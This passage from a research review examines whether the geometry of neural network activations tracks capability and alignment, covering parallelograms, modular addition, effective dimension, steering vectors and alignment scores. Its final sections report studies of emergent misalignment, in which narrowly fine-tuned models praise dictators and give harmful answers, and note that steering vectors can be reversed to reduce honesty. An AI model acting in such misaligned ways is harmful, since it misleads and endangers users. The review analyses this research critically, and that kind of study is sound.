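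Both kinds of measure can therefore give false positives and false negatives. Two separate clusters can produce parallel offsets without any relation between individual pairs, and a badly chosen set of pictures can produce a high RSA score without any shared features. Conversely, word length can hide a consistent offset, and two networks that both compute XOR can have a negative RSA score.

An exact parallelogram remains one under linear changes, but testing for an approximate parallelogram requires an angle or a distance, which linear changes can alter. A measure that ignores all linear changes can also be useless for comparing systems. Yao and colleagues cite a proof by Simon Kornblith and others for networks with at least as many units as there are stimuli. If each network's activations for the stimuli are linearly independent, some linear change turns one network's activations into another's,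 so the measure can't distinguish the networks. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, far more than the number of stimuli in a test with a few hundred words.

### Choosing an inner product

Lengths and angles both come from an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The usual rule is the dot product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) asked in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* whether this is the right rule for a language model.

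A language model's last step takes the dot product of a vector for the text so far with a vector for each possible next word. The higher the dot product, the more probable the word. If the text's vector is (2, 3) and a word's vector is (4, 1), the dot product is 8 + 3 = 11. If we multiply the second coordinate of every word vector by 10 and divide the second coordinate of every text vector by 10, the word's vector becomes (4, 10), the text's becomes (2, 0.3), and their dot product is still 8 + 3 = 11. Any invertible linear change to the word vectors can be offset by a matching change to the text vectors, leaving every probability the same.

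The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it does not single out one set of coordinates over another. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary cosines between these vectors to be meaningful.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one trained model are facts about that model. They add that anyone drawing a more general conclusion must check that the angles stay the same when training is repeated from different starting points.

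Park and colleagues propose a "causal inner product", which puts two concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. Language and gender can, for example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't, because a word can't be changed in both ways at once.

To estimate it, they assume that knowing one such concept for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary reveals little about the other. They therefore whiten the space, so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction. In the invented example, whitening turns the original and stretched parallelograms into the same square, which raises the RSA score between them from −0.39 to 1.

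A direction for reading a concept from a text's vector and a direction for changing that concept in the output are different kinds of object and generally don't coincide. Park and colleagues also prove that their causal inner product converts one into the other. Their experiments with LLaMA-2 support this and suggest that the causal inner product fits the meanings of words better than the usual one.

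Later evidence is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that features learned from a model's output word vectors had no coherent meaning unless the vectors were whitened first. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whether the proposal helps match representations of different languages, using 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening did no measurably better than a control that stretched the space by the same amounts in other directions.

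Whitening can also remove useful structure. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows that after whitening, words for joy are at about right angles to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words in its vocabulary, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, and their angles would carry no information. Real models have far fewer dimensions than words, but even random vectors were nearly perpendicular in the tests with untrained models.

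The method also needs pairs of single words that differ in just one concept. Such pairs are hard to think of for truthfulness or sycophancy, two of the concepts that matter most for AI safety. A causal inner product is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about a model and tested.

### Comparing stated hypotheses

Dujmović and colleagues object to a particular use of RSA, not to the method itself. In the use they criticize, researchers compare two complex systems on a large set of natural images and infer a shared mechanism from a high score. They defend a different use, in which a researcher writes down the table that each hypothesis predicts and compares these tables with the observed one.

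Suppose we want to know whether a brain area responds to the ripeness of apples or to their colour, an example Pohl and colleagues use for other purposes. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red and every unripe one is green, the two hypotheses predict the same table, and no measurement can tell them apart. Adding ripe green apples and unripe red ones solves the problem. With one apple of each kind, the predicted tables have a correlation of −0.5, so the observed table can't match both.

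*Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, by Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), recommends more studies in which researchers manipulate images for a theoretical reason. The same advice applies to language models. For example, a researcher who suspects that word length shapes the activations can choose words whose length is unrelated to their meaning.

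Even with good stimuli, the analysis is biased towards strong features. If the area responds to both colour and ripeness but much more to colour, its table will match the colour hypothesis. Researchers can test for ripeness separately by comparing the responses to ripe and unripe green apples, but only if they already suspect that ripeness matters. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect and overlook others that matter just as much.

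Even a clear match does not show that the brain uses the information. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment that tested this directly in monkeys. When researchers electrically stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, the monkeys' reports of what they had seen shifted towards that direction.

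## Does geometry track capability?

To track capability, geometric regularity must be present in good models and missing from bad ones. The clearest case is very small networks that learn to add. The evidence weakens, and sometimes reverses, as the networks and tasks get larger.

### Parallelograms in learned addition

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) studies grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but answers new ones correctly only much later. The paper's simplest network learns a vector for each whole number. To add two numbers, it sums their vectors and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that outputs the answer. The numbers start as arbitrary symbols, so any ordering of their vectors, such as 3 lying between 2 and 4, has to come from training.

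Suppose training has placed 1, 2, 3 and 4 at (1,2), (1,4), (1,6) and (1,8). The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both (2,10), because the offset from 1 to 2 equals the offset from 3 to 4, as the parallelogram rule requires. The decoder receives the same input in both cases, so once it has learned that 1 + 4 is 5, it will also answer 2 + 3 correctly without having seen that sum. If 3 were at (1,7) instead, the total for 2 + 3 would be (2,11), halfway between the totals that mean 5 and 6.

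Training creates these parallelograms when it includes enough sums with the same answer. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both in the training set, and the decoder never gives the same output for different inputs, the network can get both right only if the positions of 1 and 4 add up to the same total as those of 2 and 3. Too few such constraints leave the spacing uneven. For example, placing 0, 1, 2 and 3 at positions 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line makes 0 + 3 equal to 1 + 2. But 1 + 1 then lands at 2 and 0 + 2 lands at 5, so learning one doesn't help with the other. For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated that the constraints start to force even spacing when training covers about 40% of the 55 possible sums. The networks they trained changed at about the same point.

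Each network's score was the share of possible parallelograms that its number vectors formed. Evenly spaced vectors score 1, and random vectors almost always score 0. Predictions of how accurate each network could be over all the sums, made from the vectors alone, agreed well with the measured accuracy. Networks that only memorized their training sums did not develop the structure. So here, unlike with word vectors, the poor reasoners lack the pattern.

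However, the parallelograms matter so much because the network always adds the two vectors and gives the decoder only the total. Equal totals are then the most direct way for learning one sum to help with another. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, can combine its inputs in other ways. Liu and colleagues also trained one on addition modulo 53, in which the count returns to 0 after 52. Its number vectors formed a circle at about the time it began to generalize. They note that a plot can miss structure, which makes it hard to show that generalization happens only when structure is present.

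### What a circle of numbers is for

Addition on a clock is addition modulo 12, so 10 + 3 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. They found networks that represented the numbers in circles but seemed to use those circles in different ways.

In the Clock method, the network adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires it to multiply their coordinates. In the Pizza method, it takes the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 4 is in the same direction from the centre as the midpoint of 2 and 3. The midpoint of 8 and 9, which also add up to 5 on a clock, is in the opposite direction, on the same line through the centre.

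With a single circle, the Pizza method can't tell apart the sums of pairs on opposite sides of the clock, because every such pair has its midpoint at the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The networks solve this by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each.

Counting parallelograms would miss the regularity of both methods, as it would for the circle of months. On the clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 4 is 0.71 of the way from the centre to the edge, and the midpoint of 2 and 3 is 0.97 of the way, so the four points don't form a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements might count as parallelograms only under a measure of distance that reflects how the decoder works.

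One network that Zhong and colleagues examined had six circles in its number vectors. Three of them were enough for 99.7% accuracy. The other three looked just as regular, but they produced only 16.7% accuracy on their own and contributed little to the network's final answers. Counting circles would therefore have overestimated how much of the geometry the network used.

Networks whose number vectors formed lines or more complicated curves, rather than circles, also reached perfect accuracy. By a strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular number vectors, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. A missing circle is therefore weak evidence that a network can't add.

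Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the claim that the Clock and the Pizza are two different methods. They re-examined networks published by Zhong and colleagues, analysing all the first-layer neurons that respond to one circle as a group. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions, and the points formed the same disc. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

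If they are right, the best-known example of two algorithms using the same geometry is wrong. But their experiments provide a milder example. When a network received the two number vectors side by side, instead of added or mixed by attention, its first layer formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four dimensions. So representing numbers as a circle doesn't determine what the next layer does with them.

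The number of circles also varies with the type of network, and more circles evidently don't mean a more advanced one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work that found three to eight circles in one-layer transformers. Simple one-layer networks without attention had a number of circles equal to about half the modulus, which would be 29 for addition modulo 59.

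### Effective dimension in larger models

Larger models rarely have a task for which anyone can list the right parallelograms, so researchers use more general measures. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how many dimensions a model's activations effectively occupy. If the variances along the main directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

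effective dimension = (sum of the λs)² / (sum of the squared λs).

Two directions with equal variance give 2. Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or 1.22, because one direction dominates.

Yadav compared this number, measured at the end of each network, with accuracy:

| Models | Task | Correlation with accuracy | After controlling for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 image classifiers | ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.67 |
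| The same 52 | CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 8 text models | Positive or negative sentiment | −0.96 | −0.90 |
| 4 text models | Whether one sentence follows from another | −0.94 | not reported |

Higher effective dimension went with better performance in image classifiers but worse performance in text models, although Yadav calls effective dimension a domain-agnostic predictor. Someone who applied the rule from images to the text models would have picked BERT-tiny, which had the highest effective dimension (4.43) but the lowest accuracy on sentiment (83.5%).

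The number of classes may explain part of the reversal. The average activations for ten classes span at most nine dimensions around their common centre, and those for two classes span only one. A model fine-tuned to separate positive from negative sentences might therefore do best with an effective dimension near 1, and the most accurate one had 1.27. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a classifier for it can use many more dimensions. If this is the explanation, the best effective dimension depends on the task, and a high or low value means little by itself.

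The comparison with size uses the logarithm of the number of parameters and does not separate out the effects of training method or final-layer width, which sets an upper limit on effective dimension. Models from the same family also resemble each other, so the 52 classifiers are not fully independent. Only one task, which included just four models, calls for much reasoning: deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

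Training seems to affect effective dimension a lot. In one of Yadav's experiments on CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 had an accuracy of 94.4% and an effective dimension of 4.1. In another, the same architecture had an accuracy of 86.8% and an effective dimension of 9.8. The less accurate versions of ResNet34 and DenseNet121 also had more than twice the effective dimension of the more accurate ones. These pairs go against the trend across the 52 classifiers, although details of the measurement may have differed between the experiments.

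Yadav did not measure accuracy for 15 language models that generate text, including GPT-2, Qwen and Phi-2. The reported correlation of 0.69 is between final effective dimension and "compression", which is the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial dimension. Both quantities include the final dimension, so they would tend to correlate even if neither was related to model quality. If a higher final dimension meant a better model, the best of the 15 would be OPT-125M, one of the smallest, and the worst would be GPT-2 XL, behind the three smaller versions of GPT-2.

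### Does adding noise test the geometry?

Yadav also tried to show that geometry causes accuracy, by adding random noise to the activations just before the final layer of three image classifiers. Effective dimension rose, accuracy fell, and the two changes had a correlation of −0.94.

Noise changes the geometry, but it also destroys information, which would lower accuracy even if the geometry stayed the same. Noise also raised effective dimension while lowering accuracy, whereas across image classifiers a higher effective dimension went with better accuracy. In ResNet18, effective dimension rose from 9.8 to 229, but accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. In DenseNet121, accuracy fell by 75.7 points, so this one network probably contributes much of the correlation.

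In the opposite experiment, Yadav kept only the directions of greatest variation. ResNet18 lost almost no accuracy with nine directions but about three points with eight. This is expected with ten classes, whose averages span at most nine dimensions. The result shows that most of the 512 dimensions were unnecessary for this task. It doesn't show that effective dimension affects accuracy, because accuracy stayed the same while effective dimension fell from 9.8 to 8.1.

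A better test would change the geometry without losing any information. One way is to rescale a coordinate and compensate in the next step, as in Park and colleagues' argument about word vectors. In a layer with variances of 9 and 1, multiplying the second coordinate by 3 raises the effective dimension from 1.22 to 2, but the outputs stay the same if the next layer's weights for that coordinate are divided by 3. Effective dimension can therefore change a lot without affecting accuracy, though it may still be a useful sign of how a network was trained.

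### Predicting which model will transfer

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) treat geometry as this kind of symptom and compare it to blood pressure. They asked whether the geometry of an image classifier's activations for familiar classes predicts how useful its activations will be for new classes. They measured usefulness by freezing the network and training only a linear classifier on the new images.

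One study treated the activations for each class as a cloud of points and measured two properties of the clouds. The first is a version of effective dimension that gives more weight to the points that matter for separating the classes. The second, "utility", is low when a network has compressed its clouds more than is needed to separate them. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, all with test accuracies between 88% and 95%, those with higher values of these measures generally did better on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Test accuracy was a weak and inconsistent predictor. The researchers interpret this to mean that a network with heavily compressed clouds relies on a few features that suit only the original classes.

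Chou and colleagues then applied the measures to published ImageNet models that come in an older and a newer version. This is a stronger comparison than Yadav's because both versions have the same architecture and therefore the same size and width. The newer version always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Across 14 architectures and nine new sets of images, the version with the higher geometric scores did better in 92 of 126 cases, or 73%. They report that choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

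But the geometric scores favoured the older version for 13 of the 14 architectures. Always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases, or 67%. The geometric measures did better than this rule only on WideResNet, where they correctly favoured the newer version. For the three vision transformers, they were right in only 12 of 27 cases. The versions also differ in training method, which may have changed both the geometry and how well the models transferred.

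The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence, since Chou and colleagues trained those networks themselves and varied only a few settings for each architecture. But the best predictor depends on the kind of generalization. When the new images were corrupted versions of the familiar classes, ordinary test accuracy predicted performance best. Untrained networks have very high-dimensional clouds but generalize poorly, so high dimension is a good sign only among networks that have already learned the original task. None of these tasks requires multi-step reasoning.

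### Do capable models become alike?

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is about similarity between models rather than a particular shape. Yadav summarizes it as saying that different AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that as vision and language models grow, they increasingly place the same items close together. If this is right, similarity to other strong models might be a sign of capability.

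Some of this similarity could come from size alone. Consider two networks whose activations are completely random and unrelated. If each has a width of d and we compare them on n stimuli, their expected score on centered kernel alignment (CKA) is about

d / (n + d).

With 1,000 stimuli, the similarity expected by chance is 0.33 for a width of 500 and 0.80 for a width of 4,000, so wider networks would appear to converge even if they had learned nothing. Shuffling the stimuli for one network reveals this baseline. One can also count how many of each stimulus's nearest neighbours the two networks share. With ten neighbours out of 1,000 stimuli, chance agreement is about 1% at any width.

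Depth causes a different problem if researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The highest score tends to rise by chance as the number of pairs grows, so the shuffled baseline has to include the same search for the best pair.

Agreement beyond these baselines would be real but could still have causes other than capability. Larger models often train on much of the same data, and easily learned features can dominate the comparison, as they did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. Convergence also isn't necessary for good performance, at least on simple tasks, since some of the transformers that learned modular addition perfectly had circles and others had quite different curves.

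### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an even clearer example of networks that perform equally well but differ internally. One of its networks draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a small set of variations. Each picture was produced by a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour.

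Kumar and colleagues started a network with the same architecture from random weights and trained it with ordinary gradient descent until it drew practically the same skull. Because the input is a position in the picture, they could display each unit's activations across all pixels as an image. Left–right symmetry appears early in the bred network and persists through the layers, whereas in the trained network the units form an irregular patchwork and the symmetry appears only at the output.

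Changing one weight at a time also had different effects in the two networks. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's organization "unified" and "factored" because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the trained network's organization "fractured" and "entangled". The difference remained when they looked at combinations of units, so it probably doesn't result from the choice of axes.

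No test of the finished picture could tell these networks apart, so their geometry doesn't track capability if capability means only current performance. But they might differ in how well they can learn something new.

### Why equal output need not mean equal ability to adapt

The difference is easier to see in a simpler network that outputs a number's absolute value, so that 3 and −3 both give 3. A unified network might have one weight, k, that sets the slope on both sides of zero, while a fractured network might have separate weights for positive and negative numbers. Both give the correct output for every number when all the weights are 1.

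Now suppose we train both networks on positive numbers only, with a new slope of 1.2. The unified network's outputs change for both positive and negative numbers, while the fractured network's change only for positive ones. The unified network is right about negative numbers if the new rule is symmetric, and the fractured network is right if the rule changed only for positive numbers. A regular representation therefore helps when the new task keeps the same regularity.

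Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this idea with networks that drew the same V-shaped graph. They repeatedly trained the networks on a new slope and then on the original one, using only the positive half of the graph, and then checked the negative half. Networks designed by hand to be symmetric forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and a similar experiment with Picbreeder pictures gave the same result. But too large a change of slope could break the symmetric organization, even though the new target was also symmetric.

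The two-weight network in the example wouldn't forget anything either, since training on positive numbers never changes its other weight. So the forgetting must come mostly from entanglement, where one weight affects both halves in unrelated ways. Lehman and Stanley also reduced forgetting by training new networks to copy the unified representations, which makes a purely architectural explanation less likely.

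Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to produce regular activations directly. While a small transformer learned division modulo 97, they trained another network to compress and reconstruct its activations, and rewarded the transformer for making this easy. Adding this reward to weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, cut the number of steps the transformer needed to reach 99% accuracy on new problems by a factor of about 12. This was the median result over eight runs, and it counts only the transformer's training steps.

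This is an intervention on the activations, so it is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across finished models. But other constraints on a network also speed up grokking. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on addition, randomly switching off units during training was enough to remove the delay. The speed-up may therefore come from constraining the network in general rather than from geometric regularity. Both of Sheppard and colleagues' transformers reached nearly perfect accuracy, so on this task the geometric training affected their learning speed but not their final performance.

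### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models may have the same hidden flaw as the trained skull network. For example, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. A single procedure for addition shouldn't depend on what is being counted. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it might have learned more cases without learning one procedure that covers them all.

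Their hypothesis is therefore hard to test from behaviour, because a failure counts as a sign of fracture but a success doesn't count against it. Evidence from inside a model is more useful, but mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which Claude added 36 and 59 partly with rough rules about numbers near 40 and 50. But when Feucht and colleagues copied activations between questions about months and ordinary sums in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's answers changed as if both used the same addition. This is much closer to the unified organization of the bred skull.

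A network that draws one picture also differs from a language model in a way that matters for the hypothesis. It is trained on one symmetric object, so it can succeed by learning each half separately. A language model is trained on a huge number of examples of the same regularity, and storing each case separately would take up capacity it could use for other things. Kumar and colleagues think training on many skulls might unify the representation but might also just produce more fracture.

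Gradient descent does not always produce fractured networks. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that it can find compositional solutions, which build the picture from reusable parts, but only for a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. Fracture is also a matter of degree. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI models chose the pictures. Changing the weights of the network that drew a skull mostly produced other skulls, but no weight neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes.

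The skull example proves that good performance doesn't guarantee a tidy representation. But a network that produces only one image can't show how often this happens in language models or how much it harms them.

### Paths through activations

A model that reasons in writing produces a new activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so its activations trace a path. *The Geometry of Reasoning* found that the steps along such paths are similar when deductions share the same logic. But the models were processing prewritten deductions, so the similarity doesn't show whether the models would reason correctly on their own.

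A test of whether a path's shape predicts correct answers has to control for the path's length, because shape depends on length. Suppose every token moves the activation one unit in a random direction. After n tokens, the activation is typically about √n units from where it started. The path's straightness is this distance divided by its total length, n, or about 1/√n. A solution of 200 tokens would score about 0.07, and one of 400 tokens would score 0.05. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, their paths will tend to be less straight, so straightness will predict correct answers even though the paths are random.

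Harder problems make this worse because they lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes. A fairer test would compare several attempts by the same model at the same problem, using the same number of tokens from each. The shape of the path would also have to predict success better than simpler measures, such as the probability the model assigns to its own answer.

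## Can geometry show whether a model is aligned?

A consistent direction for harm or honesty in a model's activations shows that the model can represent that concept, but not how it tends to behave.

Suppose two models represent each request by a single number, 1 if it is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. Each model multiplies this number by a weight and helps if the result is positive. The first model's weight is −1, so it refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones. The second model's weight is 1, so it does the opposite. The models differ only in this weight. Their activations are identical, so they get the same score on any measure of offsets, decoding accuracy or representational similarity.

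In a real model, later layers also represent the decision to help or refuse, so the difference would show up there. But a researcher has to know which direction represents refusal, and can learn this only by checking how the model behaves.

### How to compute a steering vector

Researchers often change a model's behaviour with a steering vector, which is usually an average offset. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied the most common recipe:

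1. Take a question with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. For honesty, the question might be "Is the sky often blue?", with "Yes" as the honest answer and "No" as the dishonest one.
2. Give the model the question with each answer attached, and record the activation at the answer in one layer.
3. Subtract the activation for the answer without the behaviour from the activation for the answer with it.
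4. Average these offsets over many questions.
5. Add the average, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations while it answers new questions.

This applies the parallelogram idea to answers instead of words. The method assumes that the offset from a dishonest answer to an honest one is about the same for every question.

Braun and colleagues measured how far this holds with the average cosine between each offset and the steering vector. This average is closely related to the offset concentration score, and Fournier and colleagues proved a formula that converts one into the other when all the offsets are equally long. With 250 questions, the average cosine would be about 0.06 even if the offsets pointed in unrelated directions.

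As with word pairs, the average offset is the same however the answers are paired, so successful steering is evidence only of a shift shared by a whole class of answers.

### What agreement among offsets predicts

Braun and colleagues tested 36 sets of multiple-choice questions on Meta's language model Llama-2-7B-chat. Each set was about one behaviour, such as a personality trait, a political attitude or a potentially dangerous tendency. For each behaviour, they computed a steering vector from 250 questions, then measured on 500 others how much it raised the model's preference for the answer that showed the behaviour.

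Steering had a larger average effect on behaviours with more agreement among their offsets, and it moved fewer of their answers the wrong way. It was still unreliable, making the desired answer less likely on about a third of all test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and at 50% the vector is no better than chance at moving an answer in the intended direction.

Part of the link between agreement and the size of the effect comes from the method, because offsets that point in different directions average to a shorter vector. Three offsets of (2,0) average to (2,0), while (2,0), (0,2) and (0,−2), which are equally long, average to about (0.67,0). Most of the experiments added the vector at its original length, so a behaviour with scattered offsets got a weaker push. The share of answers that moved the wrong way is better evidence, since shortening a vector doesn't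 by itself reverse its effect.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, reports these experiments in more detail. It uses the same model and questions, so it isn't an independent replication. The thesis confirms that steerable behaviours had individual offsets that were longer as well as more consistent, which would also make their steering vectors longer.

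Braun's comparison of prompts is the most informative part of the study for the parallelogram idea. Braun computed steering vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five examples. For the same behaviour, cosine similarities between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet no type clearly steered better than the others, and with each type, between 29% and 43% of answers moved in the wrong direction.

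So there is no single "honesty direction" that all of these methods recover. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar average effects, though they may not affect the same questions. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt tended to be easy to steer with another, but the correlations were much weaker for individual questions, and some were negative.

Adding an instruction or examples also made the offsets agree much more. For prompts that relied on an instruction rather than a supplied answer, even vectors computed from ten pairs had nearly settled, with a cosine above 0.95 for most behaviours. But this agreement did not improve steering. An instruction such as "be honest" presumably changes the activations in much the same way for every question, so it can make offsets parallel whether or not they reflect how the model represents honesty. Agreement therefore predicted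 success when Braun compared behaviours under one type of prompt, but not across types of prompt.

The opposite problem can occur when the prompt includes the answer. The offset from "No" to "Yes" contains the difference between those two words as well as the difference in behaviour. If "Yes" is the honest answer to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, the word difference points in opposite directions for the two halves, which lowers the agreement but cancels out in the average.

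Braun also measured how well activations with the behaviour separated from those without it along the steering vector. Steering tended to work better for behaviours whose activations separated more. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the two groups overlapped along the steering vector but not along the direction found by linear discriminant analysis. That doesn't establish a hidden direction for the behaviour, because the method was applied to the same 1,000 activations it was fitted to. In 4,096 dimensions, it could almost certainly have separated them even with random labels.

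These experiments show only how steerable a behaviour is within one model. They don't compare better models with worse ones, and anyone who can add a vector to make a model more honest can also subtract it to make the model less honest.

### Scoring a whole model

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*, propose a geometric score for alignment itself. The index measures how well a model's activations for safe and unsafe text form two separate clusters. It is a weighted average, with equal weights by default, of two standard measures of clustering. Write n for the number of activations, d for the distance between the two cluster averages, and W for the sum of the squared distances from each activation to its own cluster's average. The first measure is

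n × d² / W,

which is the inverse of the Xie–Beni index. The other, the Calinski–Harabasz index, compares the scatter between clusters with the scatter inside them. For two clusters of equal size it is

(n − 2)/4 × n × d² / W.

Borah and colleagues describe the index's two measures as capturing local and global structure. But with two equal clusters, one measure is a multiple of the other. With 1,000 activations, for example, the second is about 250 times as large as the first. In this case, the index measures only how far apart the clusters are compared with their spread.

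Swapping the labels "safe" and "unsafe" does not change the index. The two models at the start of this section would therefore get the same score, even though one refuses harmful requests and the other refuses harmless ones.

Another problem is that the safe and unsafe prompts differ in topic, so a model can separate them without being inclined to refuse either. The safe prompts come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and include "Which planet is known as the 'Red Planet'?" The unsafe ones come from collections of harmful requests and include "How can I launder money without detection?" Borah and colleagues acknowledge that topic or wording could produce spurious clusters. A fairer test would compare the question about laundering money with one like "How do banks detect money laundering?"

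They also train one weight per layer to combine the layers so that the safe and unsafe examples are as far apart as possible. So few weights can't create clusters where none exist, but the training favours the layers where the two groups differ most, even if they differ in topic rather than safety.

They compared the index with G-Eval, in which GPT-4 rates a model's answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. All the models were versions of Llama-2-Chat 7B, and all the scores are on a scale from 0 to 1:

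| Model | AQI | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human preferences between answers (DPO) | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Trained with human feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Trained on conversations, with no safety data | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| The first model again, with hostile prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The two columns agree closely, but they cover only three models, because the last row is the first model with different prompts. Changing the prompts lowered that model's index from 0.85 to 0.40 without any change to its weights, so the index can't be a fixed property of the model.

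Borah and colleagues also present cases where the index and the ratings differ, which they take as evidence that the index detects hidden problems. In one, they continued training the first model on ordinary conversations. Its G-Eval score barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82, but its index fell from 0.85 to 0.68. They interpret this drop as a warning that came before any change in the outputs. They compared only two checkpoints, though, so the result doesn't show that behaviour later got worse. The drop might only mean that ordinary training changed how the model represents exam questions.

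In another case, adding phrases such as "for educational use only" to unsafe requests raised G-Eval from 0.32 to 0.81 but the index only from 0.34 to 0.42. The added phrases may have misled the rater, as Borah and colleagues suggest. But they don't change the subject of the request, so a measure of topic would also have changed little.

The index hardly changes when the model's answers become more random, which they count as a further advantage. At the highest level of randomness they tried, the index was 0.81 and G-Eval was 0.42. But users receive those random answers, so if the answers really are worse, the index misses something that matters to users.

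If agreement with the ratings validates the index and disagreement shows that the index is better than the ratings, no result could count against it. Settling the matter would require testing whether the index predicts harmful behaviour on new kinds of request, using models that behave differently but can all recognize the topic. All the evidence so far comes from the paper that introduced the index, and there seems to be no independent test.

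### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Better evidence about geometry and behaviour comes from models that researchers have deliberately made worse. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators. When they instead presented the same code in the training data as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and others have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports.

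One explanation is that training on a narrow subject moves the model along a direction that affects its behaviour on every subject. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that safe behaviour depends on shared directions, and that narrow training suppresses or reverses them.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. This controls for topic much better than comparing exam questions with criminal requests.

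For each of four subjects, including code and medicine, Nadaf kept the four main directions of these differences. The four resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, which is 657 times as much as random subspaces would, though random subspaces are a weak baseline. The corresponding subspaces for style, such as formal versus casual, overlapped even more across subjects, at 0.801. The part shared by the persona subspaces overlapped with the part shared by the style subspaces by only 0.182, which is stronger evidence that the persona directions are distinct from style.

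Nadaf then tested whether the persona subspace affects behaviour. Misaligned answers here are coherent ones that another language model rated below 30 out of 100 for alignment:

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with the subspace removed from the activations | 0.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| Original model, nothing added | 0.0% |
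| Original model, subspace added at increasing strength | up to 45.4% |

These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the subspace, at least for the kind of misalignment this training produces. The random subspace had as many dimensions as the real one but accounted for less of the model's activity, so removing it changed the activations less.

The well-behaved original model already contained the subspace, though, so finding a consistent direction for a reckless persona can't show whether a model is misaligned. To tell, one has to know whether the model has moved along that direction.

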